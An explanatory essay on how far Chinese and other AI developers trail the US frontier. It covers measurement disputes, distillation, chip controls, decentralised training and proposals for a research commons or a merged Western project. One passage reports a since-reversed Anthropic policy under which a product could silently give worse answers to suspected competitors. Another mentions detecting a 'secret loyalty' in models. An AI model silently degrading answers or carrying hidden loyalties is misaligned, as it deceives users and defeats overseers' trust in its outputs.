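Studies can give very different figures even for the same event. In the forum study, DeepSeek's R1 caught up with OpenAI's o1-preview after 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues put R1 12 points behind on their combined score, and count DeepSeek as catching up only with an improved version in May 2025, after 8.5 months.

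The cyclical account could explain some of the disagreement. Followers look close when measured just before a leader's jump and far behind when measured just after. For example, CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind the frontier in hacking and six months behind in general ability. Epoch AI's figures show a larger gap in hacking (six to seven months) than in general ability (four). CAISI had compared GLM-5.2 with a model from before the April jump, while Epoch AI made its hacking comparison in October.

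Results on general capability indices from the end of 2026 suggest that the leaders have moved further ahead since Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November. The model's release also increased the leader's margin over Kimi on Artificial Analysis' index from 12 points to 19.

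Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, but AISI's December result shows no such slide in hacking so far.

### What unreleased models could hide

All these lags are measured from one public release to another. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They estimate that Anthropic released Fable 114 days after it finished training Mythos, assuming that training ended in mid-February 2026.

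Followers also finish their models before releasing them, so the lag between public releases differs from the true lag only by the difference between the two delays. Suppose a follower releases a matching model five months after the leader. If the leader had held its model back for four months and the follower for one, the true lag was eight months. If both had held theirs back for four months, it was five. Nobody outside the companies knows how long each side usually waits, but American developers probably wait longer, partly because they spend more time on safety testing.

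Limited releases cause a similar difficulty. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, and evaluators tested closed models with some safeguards switched off. Measuring the lag from April therefore means comparing Chinese models with a capability that almost no American customer could use at the time.

### American developers compared with China

The best models from four American companies were close together on Epoch AI's index in May 2026:

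| Developer | Best score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 159 |
| Google | 157 |
| Anthropic | 156 |
| Meta | 155 |
| Moonshot (China) | 152 |

Meta trailed OpenAI by about as much as Moonshot trailed Meta. Each score is uncertain by several points, so the order of companies ranked next to each other means little.

The leading American companies also change places often. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic between them released a new model every 51 days on average from late 2025 to August 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, and that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic took the record with Fable 5.2.

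A Chinese model can briefly outrank the models of most American companies. ABC News reported that Kimi K3 was third on Artificial Analysis' ranking in July, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and ahead of every model from Google and Meta. By mid-September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap between the two countries "narrow and fragile".

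The gap was clearer in November, when the top three American developers were within 5 points of one another on Artificial Analysis' index and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 14 points below the third. America's lead is therefore more secure than any American company's. OpenAI can take first place from Anthropic with a single release, but China would have to overtake every leading American developer at once.

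China's position doesn't depend on one company either. *Red Lines* (2026), a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), which carries a Chinese translation of the report, summarises it as putting China 3 to 12 months behind. That range is wide enough to include nearly every estimate above.

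### Countries without a frontier developer

Much less is known about the rest of the world, because evaluators concentrate on the United States and China. Even counting the countries with a frontier developer requires some judgement. In October 2025, Epoch AI listed Google DeepMind, which is based in London, under both Britain and the United States. Seven months later it listed the company's models under the United States alone.

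France has one of the strongest developers outside the two leading countries, Mistral. Its Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 134.2 on the index as Epoch AI calculated it that October. OpenAI's o1-preview, released eight months before Mistral's model, scored 134.6, and o3, released the month before it, scored 144. The United Arab Emirates was further behind in 2023. Its Falcon-40B scored about 104, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

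These measurements are old, and Mistral may have gained or lost ground since. But other countries have little computing power with which to catch up. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves roughly 18% for everyone else.

A country doesn't need its own developer to have a fairly recent model. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 came out a week before Mistral Medium 3 and scored about a point higher, so a French ministry running a model on its own machines could have done at least as well with Qwen3. Capability takes longer to reach smaller models, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

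For most countries, the lag that matters is therefore that of the best open-weight model they can run. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a data centre, so a government without one has to rent machines abroad or use a weaker model. The supply of strong open-weight models depends mainly on a few Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights.

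## Why followers catch up and why leaders pull ahead

For years, followers have stayed a few months behind the leaders, neither overtaking them nor ceasing to compete. One explanation is that the same progress helps both. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) illustrate this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* with a simple model of what developers get for their money.

### Two effects of cheaper training

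The performance a developer gets for its training budget depends on how many computer operations each dollar buys and how well its training methods use them. Both improve over time. The number of operations per dollar on AI chips has doubled about every two years. The compute needed to train a language model to a given performance has also halved every 10 to 25 months because of better methods. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

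This progress lets more developers afford a given level of performance (the access effect) and gives every developer, including the richest, a better model for the same money (the performance effect). Pilz and colleagues imagine a large developer, a middle-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. The large developer reaches a new ability first, followed by the company and then the individual, but by the time the company catches up, the large developer has another ability that nobody else has. If these abilities are dangerous, the leader encounters each one first and everyone else gets it later, so fears about a wide gap and fears about wide access can both be justified.

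The example assumes that budgets stay fixed, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that nobody uses a model someone else trained, none of which is true in practice. Leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Leaders have also become less willing to publish their methods. Both trends widen the gap, while publishing weights narrows it by giving people a model they could never have paid to train.

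### Ceilings and captive customers

A follower can catch up completely if the leader has no room left to improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so there is little to gain from a better one. Extra performance can also stop being useful while it is still possible. For example, a device that obeys a fixed list of spoken commands gains nothing from recognising rarer words. Pilz and colleagues call both cases performance ceilings. School mathematics may be close to a ceiling, since DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 97% and GPT-5.5 scores 100%.

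Ceilings affect safety as well as sales. If a model needs only a certain level of skill to help make a weapon, the leader's extra skill doesn't make the follower's model less dangerous. The leader may be able to defend against it with a better model, or with more copies of an equally good one, but Pilz and colleagues warn that even superior models may not be enough for defence in fields that favour attackers, such as biotechnology.

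A leader can also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which made it harder to switch to a competitor. Early profits can pay for economies of scale too. Naam observes that customers can switch models very easily, which suggests that these winner-takes-all effects are weak so far. Switching is probably easier for a software company that buys answers from a model than for an office worker whose model came with the word processor.

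In direct contests, even a small advantage can win nearly everything. A slightly better chess program beats its opponent consistently, and in financial trading a marginally faster program can take a profit before its rivals can. A steady gap of a few points could matter much more in these fields than in office work.

### How long a poorer follower waits

The falling price of running models gives a rough idea of the access effect. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science, which cost 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later,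 it cost 0.04 cents.

Suppose a leader can spend at most *C* on a task, and a follower can spend at most *C*/*R*. If the cost of the same result falls 13-fold each year, it will be *C*/13^*t* after *t* years. The follower can pay for it once 13^*t* = *R*, so the wait is ln(*R*)/ln(13) years. That is about 6.5 months if the leader can spend four times as much as the follower, and about 11 months if it can spend ten times as much.

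The answer depends heavily on the rate. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates for particular tests and performance levels that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year:

| Yearly fall in cost | Wait if *R* = 4 | Wait if *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.23-fold (the AIME 2024 mathematics test) | 14 months | 24 months |
| 13-fold (Roodman's average) | 6.5 months | 11 months |
| 24.5-fold (the MATH 500 test) | 5 months | 9 months |
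| 1,000-fold (the highest estimate) | 2.4 months | 4 months |

The lag stays the same as long as the ratio between the two budgets does, however fast both budgets grow. At Roodman's rate, each doubling of the ratio adds 3.2 months to the lag. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year. If the same rule applied to whole companies, a follower whose spending doubled each year would fall another 3.2 months behind Anthropic every year.

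The calculation may not apply to poorer developers, because it uses the costs of running models, not of training them. In the science example, both models belonged to OpenAI. The calculation is therefore more useful for estimating when a poorer customer can afford an ability than when a poorer developer can build it. Tabarrok (2026) concludes in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open-weight models threaten the leading companies less than they appear to, since frontier models are becoming cheaper as well as better. But cheaper closed models do not make a dangerous open-weight model any less open to misuse.

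Training costs suggest a much longer lag for followers. If chips and methods for language models keep improving at the rates Pilz and colleagues cite, the cost of training a model to a given level halves every 7 to 12 months. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then trail by roughly two to three and a half years. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in less than six months, apparently with about a tenth of the training compute. Either methods now improve much faster than those 2023 estimates, or followers get a good deal of help from leaders, and probably both.

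### Three ways to make up for less compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute could stay close to them. The developer could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the answers of the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods can put a follower in the lead, and each approach closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

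Scarcity encourages followers to invent, and DeepSeek has come up with several widely admired ways to save compute. Epoch AI still expects leaders to invent at least as fast, because they have more compute for testing ideas and can pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Copying works well even when the leader publishes little. Seven months after Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting the shapes of proteins, a small academic team had come close to reproducing it. Just knowing that something is possible can persuade others to spend money on it. But a follower that learned a leader's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders can copy too,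 especially from followers that publish their weights. People also move between leaders and followers, in both directions, and take what they know with them.

Distillation helps the follower, whose model is the "student", more than the leader, whose model is the "teacher", because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a model from Alibaba. In a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a former Alibaba engineer said the appeal is that a developer pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse it many times.

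How much ability survives depends on the student and on the test. Epoch AI gives the scores of DeepSeek's R1 and of several smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers:

| Model | Parameters in use at once | Mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
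| Small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The medium student model scored nearly as high as R1 in mathematics but almost a third lower in science. Uneven losses like this may be another reason followers often look closer to leaders on well-known tests than in unfamiliar work.

Epoch AI guesses that, averaged over many abilities, distillation lets a developer use several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. If distillation cut the compute needed threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would still need another 3.3-fold reduction from elsewhere. Epoch AI acknowledges that its evidence is patchy, and some of it measures reductions in data or model size instead of compute.

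### How much of China's progress is distillation?

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In September 2026, the FBI and two other agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of buying subscriptions to American models in bulk and extracting "capabilities worth billions". China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*).

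There is good evidence that distillation is widespread in China. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found the practice spreading from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialists to prepare the training material. A study cited in the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* looked for signs of distillation in the models themselves and ranked ones from Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek at or near the top. Distillation is also legal and common elsewhere, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models.

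The scale is harder to establish. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, collects Anthropic's allegations that Chinese companies used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain answers from Claude:

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | at least 28.8 million |
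| MiniMax | at least 13 million |
| Moonshot | at least 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | at least 150,000 |

Anthropic's counts of exchanges cover different periods and haven't been independently checked. They also correspond poorly to success. Moonshot later published the strongest open-weight model despite having barely an eighth of Alibaba's alleged total, and DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges, though its R1 model brought China closest to the American frontier in January 2025. The companies may have distilled other American models more heavily, so this doesn't show that distillation was unimportant. But the counts measure effort rather than results, and SCSP itself warns that the narrowing of the gap doesn't prove what caused it.

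Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, gave Osmonbekov an example. Language models work out how each piece of a text relates to all the others, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Burke says Chinese developers, short of chips, made these calculations about ten times simpler, while American developers at first just used more compute.

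*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distillation mainly gives a model a good start. The large gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its own successes. Another model's answers help little at that stage. DeepSeek trained a version of R1 this way without starting from any distilled examples, although it was less efficient and somewhat erratic.

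Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, takes a position between these two. Epoch AI quotes him as saying that the amount of text MiniMax may have obtained from Claude could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but that reasoning ability typically requires large-scale reinforcement learning. In the podcast Lambert (2026), *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, he and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI debated whether distillation explains the gap. Lambert's main conclusion was that they were both very uncertain about where AI is heading.

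Part of the dispute comes from confusing how much distillation has contributed with how much Chinese developers would lose without it. The Zyphra researcher points out that American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to write out solutions to hard problems, and that China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Chinese developers use American models because the models are much cheaper than experts. Distillation could therefore account for a large share of past progress even if stopping it would cause only a modest delay. The official who called it the main reason may be right about the past, though the public evidence doesn't establish that, and cutting off access could still slow Chinese developers less than Washington hopes.

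### Chips, smuggling and theft

Export controls affect the gap by limiting access to compute. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. Controls on that hardware can therefore hurt Chinese developers, and in mid-November 2026 the US government announced that it would tighten them again.

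However, Chinese companies can partly get around the controls. According to *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October 2026, trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad. And if Burke is right, Chinese developers became more efficient because chips were scarce, which may have offset some of the controls' effect. Epoch AI still expects the controls to keep the gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years, but it is less sure about later years, when China may make better chips of its own.

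Parrack (2026) estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China. A leading American company has only about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, presumably because several American companies share the country's chips. Pooling their compute would increase the American advantage, but it would also bring back the dangers of a single project.

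If two countries have equally good models, the one that can run far more copies has more power. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) made this point. It predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but that America would keep its advantage in total compute, which rankings of the best models don't measure. The first prediction was a little too optimistic about China.

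Theft is the quickest way to catch up. Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without having to train it, and a stolen training method could save months of experiments. Parrack warns that leading American companies are not on course to be secure against a determined state. If so, a lead that took years to build could disappear suddenly, although the thief would still need compute to run the model at scale.

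### The slowdown of late 2026

By late November 2026, China's leading developers seemed to be slowing down. Z.ai was reportedly behind schedule, and Moonshot expected longer intervals between releases. Ahmed, who raised the possibility of a nine-month lag, blamed export controls, immature Chinese chips, and a crackdown on distillation. All three were affecting developers at once, so the slowdown doesn't show how much each one matters.

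The warning of a nine-month lag was about the future. Raschka measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at 93 days on 3 December. On the same measure, the lag would reach nine months if no Chinese developer released a stronger model before June 2027, so longer intervals between releases would be enough to make the warning come true.

Less frequent releases also raise the average lag, even when each new model catches up as far as the last one did. A follower that releases every three months is on average a month and a half further behind than on release day, and one that releases every six months is three months further behind. Some of the reported slowdown could therefore lengthen the lag without followers becoming any less skilled.

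### What the gap would be if America slowed down

All these measurements were made while American companies were going as fast as they could. People who want a careful leader to slow down need to know what would happen if it did. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that it is more useful to ask what the gap between America and China would look like if American companies slowed down without any agreement with China.

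They divide China's AI capabilities into two parts. The home-grown part comes from domestic compute, talent and data. The part derived from America comes from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers, and the use of American models to do AI development. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and is comparatively easy to restrict.

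An invented example shows why the split matters. Suppose that both countries' models improve by 12 points a year, that China is 6 points behind, and that America then halves its pace. Suppose also that some share of China's progress depends directly on American progress and halves with it. The time before China catches up is then:

| Share of China's progress that depends on America's | Time until China catches up |
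|---|---|
| None | 1 year |
| A quarter | 16 months |
| Half | 2 years |
| Three-quarters | 4 years |
| All | Never |

*America First*, a commentary from August 2026, describes a tension between two beliefs that some people hold together. They say that America can't slow down because China would overtake it, and also that China advances by copying American models. The more China's progress depends on copying, the weaker the argument against slowing down. If half of China's progress depended on America's, a six-month lead would last twice as long as it would against an independent rival.

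In one respect, the example overstates the benefit of a slowdown. A follower six months behind still has six months of American progress to learn from, even if American companies stop improving their models. Chinese distillation could therefore continue at full speed until the two countries were nearly level. After that, China would have to rely on its own inventions, so its dependence on American models does more to stop it from overtaking the US than from catching up.

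The derived part also includes things that an American slowdown wouldn't affect. Smuggled chips work just as well whatever pace American companies choose, and researchers who have returned to China keep what they learned. Restricting these flows requires better enforcement or security, which is possible with or without a slowdown. Parrack argues that slowing down would give American companies time to protect themselves against theft, and that their advantage in compute would let them speed up again later.

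Epoch AI notes that companies could also limit distillation by keeping their best models to themselves. Chinese developers would then learn less from those models, but so would everyone else, and the public would know less about what the leading companies could do. A slowdown that relied on this method would protect the American lead by widening the gap between the companies and their own customers.

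## Which kinds of decentralisation narrow the gap

When a company keeps its best model to itself, the gap between the company and its customers widens. Decentralisation ought to do the opposite, but each form of it helps some people catch up and leaves others where they were or further behind. Merging developers and restricting a release, which people propose for the sake of safety, also change who is close to the leader:

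| Change | Who gets closer to the leader | Who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A follower publishes its model's weights | Anyone with a worse model | The follower itself |
| A large company spreads training over its own sites | Nobody | All its rivals |
| Small developers train a model together over the internet | Those developers, if they can gather enough compute | Anyone who has no use for a weaker model |
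| Public and private funders pay for a shared research centre | Academic researchers | Most other people, unless the centre publishes |
| Western developers merge | The weaker developers in the merger | Everyone outside it |
| A developer gives a model only to selected organisations | Those organisations | Everyone else |

### Publishing a model's weights

Publishing a model's weights brings people close to the frontier only if that model is already close to it. Suppose a leader's best model scores 100, a follower's scores 92 and the best model a hospital has scores 70. If the follower publishes its weights, the hospital can use the 92-point model, and its distance from the leader falls from 30 points to 8. The follower is still 8 points behind. If the follower's model had scored only 75, the hospital would have gained 5 points and remained 25 behind.

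Leaders can learn from a release too. DeepSeek, for instance, has published ways to save compute that any rival can adopt. If the leader in the example gained 3 points from the follower's ideas, the hospital and the follower would both be 11 points behind. That is still much better for the hospital than being 30 points behind, but publishing would have widened the follower's gap with the leader.

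The hospital has a better model but hasn't learned how to build one. If the follower stops publishing, the hospital falls behind again as fast as the leader improves.

### The same model with unequal compute

Two actors with identical weights can still differ enormously in power. Suppose that one can run a single copy of a model and the other can run 1,000 copies at once:

| Task | One copy | 1,000 copies |
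|---|---|---|
| Answer one question | Same answer | Same answer |
| Search 1,000 programs for flaws, at one day each | 2.7 years | 1 day |
| Break into a system, if each day-long attempt has a 0.1% chance | 0.1% after a day | 63% after a day |
| Finish 100 days of work, 10 of which must be done in sequence | 100 days | About 10 days |

The extra copies don't help with the first task, but they speed up the second a thousandfold. The 63% in the third row assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently. Copies of one model often fail in the same way, so the true figure would be lower. In the last row, 1,000 copies are only about ten times as fast as one, because extra copies can't shorten the ten days of sequential work.

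A difference of this size is realistic. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest data centres had the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A university with 300 of those chips would have a thousandth as much.

Publishing weights therefore removes only part of a leader's advantage. A single copy of a model may be enough to advise someone on making a weapon, but defending a country's software against a leading developer or state may require running a great many copies. Publication can spread the full danger that worries opponents of wide access, while the protection sought by people who worry about a wide gap reaches only those with enough compute.

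Thompson (2026) explains in *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* that downloading a model saves the fixed cost of developing it, but the cost of running it grows with use. In July 2026 Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, half what OpenAI charged for its model Sol. Thompson adds that Kimi reportedly needs significantly more tokens to do the same work. If it needed twice as many, the saving on output would disappear.

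### Training over many sites

Developers normally train a model in one large data centre. The chips process a batch of data, adjust the model's weights slightly, and share the adjustments before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* points out that the work is hard to split between distant sites because the chips have to exchange updates several times a second.

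*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways of splitting up a training run. A large company can link its own data centres, which widens the gap, or many small contributors can pool their machines over the internet with nobody in central control, which narrows it. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, using ten gigawatts in all. A company that could not get that much electricity in one place could train a bigger model this way, but it would still own all of it, and nobody else would gain any capability.

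Pooling machines over the internet could help smaller developers, but home connections are slow. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second, sharing one full round of adjustments to a model with 671 billion parameters takes about eight days. Training such a model takes about 235,000 rounds, so the communication alone would take around 5,000 years.

Researchers have found several ways to reduce this:

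- **Sharing less often.** In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before combining its changes with the others'. That would cut 5,000 years to ten.
- **Sending rougher numbers.** Rounding each adjustment from 32 bits to 4 makes the messages eight times smaller, which would cut ten years to about 15 months.
- **Sending fewer numbers.** Sites can send only the largest adjustments and save up the small ones for later.
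- **Working while sending.** Sites can carry on training while the messages are on their way.

Pluralis Research, a company that specialises in training models over the internet, divides the model itself between machines, so contributors don't need a machine large enough to hold all of it.

Each of these methods makes training less efficient or the model slightly worse. With DiLoCo, going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If each further eightfold increase in sites had the same effect, a network of 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

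Epoch AI still considers it technically feasible to train frontier-scale models over the internet, but expects a shortage of compute to be the greater obstacle. The best-known run produced INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect trained on contributors' machines. The machines worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes combining their results. The model would score about 98 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 126 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5.

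| Training run | Computer operations |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² |
| Largest internet runs by December 2025 | Up to 6 × 10²³ |
| Imagined run on the largest volunteer computing network so far, for 100 days | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Imagined run on a network worth as much as Bitcoin's | 3 × 10²⁷ |

Folding@home, a network of volunteers who lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have trained a model on the scale of GPT-4. A network worth as much as Bitcoin's, about $30 billion, could have matched the frontier of late 2025. But Bitcoin pays people for the use of their machines, and developers of a free model would have to find another way to pay them.

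Frontier training runs used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest training runs over the internet. Compute for internet training had been growing 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training, so the ratio was shrinking fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI estimates five and a half years, but doubts that internet training will catch up this decade. Fast growth is also easier from a tiny base than later, when a network has to attract a significant share of the world's chips.

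Prime Intellect's choices suggest that central training is still easier. More than 800 machines across the internet contributed to INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning. This kind of training suits scattered machines because they can work for a while with a slightly outdated copy of the model. But the company trained INTELLECT-2's larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place.

If internet training did catch up, governments would find it harder to regulate frontier AI. Many proposals depend on monitoring a few big data centres, and a training run spread over thousands of small ones could escape notice. This form of decentralisation would narrow the gap, but it would also weaken one of the few ways to limit who can build a dangerous model.

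### Project Tapestry

The AI Alliance, a non-profit coalition of more than 200 organisations, is trying through *Project Tapestry* to give countries a part in building models as well as using them. Yann LeCun, the project's chief science adviser, says that most of the world downloads open-weight models but almost no one shapes how they are made. Under the plan, members train a shared model together, each on its own machines and with its own data, and exchange only weights. Each member may then adapt the shared model into one that it owns outright.

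The project published its first results on 1 September 2026. Four sites in India, Australia and the United States had trained and tuned shared models without moving any training data between sites. When one site lost its connection, the others carried on with the latest update they had. When the sites merged their weights half as often, with the same total amount of training, the result was about a third worse.

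Unequal compute was a problem here too. The Indian site had more chips and a faster network than the Australian one, finished its data first, and merged only a couple of updates from its partner. If this happens in larger runs, a shared model will mostly reflect the members with the most hardware, who need the sharing least. The researchers also trained models on culturally specific material to try to adapt them to local values. This changed the models' answers to surveys about values but did not significantly change how they behaved in open-ended use.

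So far the project has shown that institutions in different countries can train a model together, but not that they can build a strong one. It planned a small model trained from scratch for the end of 2026. A frontier-scale effort would start in summer 2027 at the earliest, and only if the members find enough compute, data and money. So for now, a country that wants a capable model of its own would do better to adapt a Chinese open-weight model.

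In the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report*, LeCun describes AI as infrastructure and says that infrastructure tends to become open over time. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski is less optimistic. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he says the internet stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept it open, while large telecoms and computing companies had every reason to close it.

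### A research commons, and rules in common

Konwinski's remedy is a "research commons", a large institution where the best researchers from many organisations could work at the frontier without joining a private company. It would need frontier-scale compute, access to the strongest models, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies. He says universities can barely get access to systems built on their own discoveries.

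Konwinski takes the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but argues that safety comes from finding and correcting errors, which requires many people to be able to look for them. He also objects to companies deciding who may do research. His example is an Anthropic policy under which its product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski thinks the company should never have assumed it had the right to make that decision.

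A commons would probably narrow the gap in knowledge more than the gap in capability. Konwinski concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, and hopes that scarcity will lead its researchers to ideas the companies miss. If they publish those ideas, the companies can use them too, and with more compute. The commons would also depend on those companies for access to their best models, unless a law guaranteed that access. Its clearest benefit would be a group of experts who don't work for a developer but understand frontier AI well enough to challenge developers' claims.

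Other proposals leave the building of models concentrated but try to spread control over how people use them. Belshaw, in *The concentration of power in AI labs*, quotes an essay by Alex Chalmers for the Cosmos Institute, which promotes philosophical work on AI. Chalmers wants bodies that know a field to set the rules for AI within it, such as doctors' associations for medicine and open-source communities for software. A few problems, such as keeping frontier weights secure or deciding which capabilities are too dangerous, are too large for these bodies and need states to act, sometimes together.

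Chalmers calls for local authority within common limits because he thinks radical decentralisers have no answer to some basic questions, including who decides when expertise is legitimate and what stops a small group from capturing a local body. He admits that under his own plan a handful of companies would still build the strongest models, however many institutions set rules for using them. But each company would have to satisfy many authorities at once instead of winning over a single regulator.

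Rules set by professional bodies could restrain a leading AI developer that needs customers in medicine, law and education. They would do much less to restrain one that used its best model in secret, because these bodies can set rules only for uses they know about.

### One Western project or several

Some people want fewer developers at the frontier. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that the United States and its allies eventually train frontier models in a joint public-private project. It would begin as a pilot, grow if that went well, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects. He argues that it could be safer, more secure and more legitimate than a project run by a single technology company or state.

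The project would bring allied governments closer to the frontier, since nearly all frontier developers are American, but it could leave other countries further behind. Belfield pairs it with an agreement under which only states with certified rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips. He thinks this agreement is enforceable because many steps in making the chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled goods used in nuclear technology has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He accepts that the plan would make much less sense if distributed training or better methods let people build frontier models without huge data centres.

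*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, weighs the general case for a merger. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental work people can. The paper looks at three effects.

Pooling compute should make a merged American project faster, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. China might respond by merging its own developers, so the American lead might not grow. China might also try to hold America back, for example by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from.

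If Western AI companies merged into a single project, they would no longer race one another, although teams inside the project still might. They would also lose the incentive to look safer than their competitors or expose their competitors' mistakes. A bigger lead over China would give the project more time to pause. But if politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they would find it harder to agree to a pause.

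Competition pushes companies to sell their best models. A single project with a monopoly would not face that pressure, so the gap between it and the public would probably widen. Fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect a secret loyalty in its models, and the project would be closer to the government than several companies would be. Laws could require it to sell access and submit to checks, but a government can repeal a law more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

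Centralising AI development in one project could strengthen or weaken security. It would leave fewer systems to defend and could bring more help from the intelligence agencies, but the project would also attract more determined thieves.

Forethought concludes that it is "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad, but guesses that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. This guess depends on two judgements that others could reasonably dispute: that governments can regulate a race between Western companies fairly well, and that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thought that chance was much higher, and that a merger would slow the race, could accept the same analysis and favour the merger.

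It also suggests arrangements between one project and many. A single project could do only the most expensive training and the safety tests, then give several companies access to nearly its best models so that they could adapt and sell them. Building would be centralised and supply would not. Alternatively, if the companies stayed separate, a government could make the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth or less of the effective compute of its best one. (Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra compute.)

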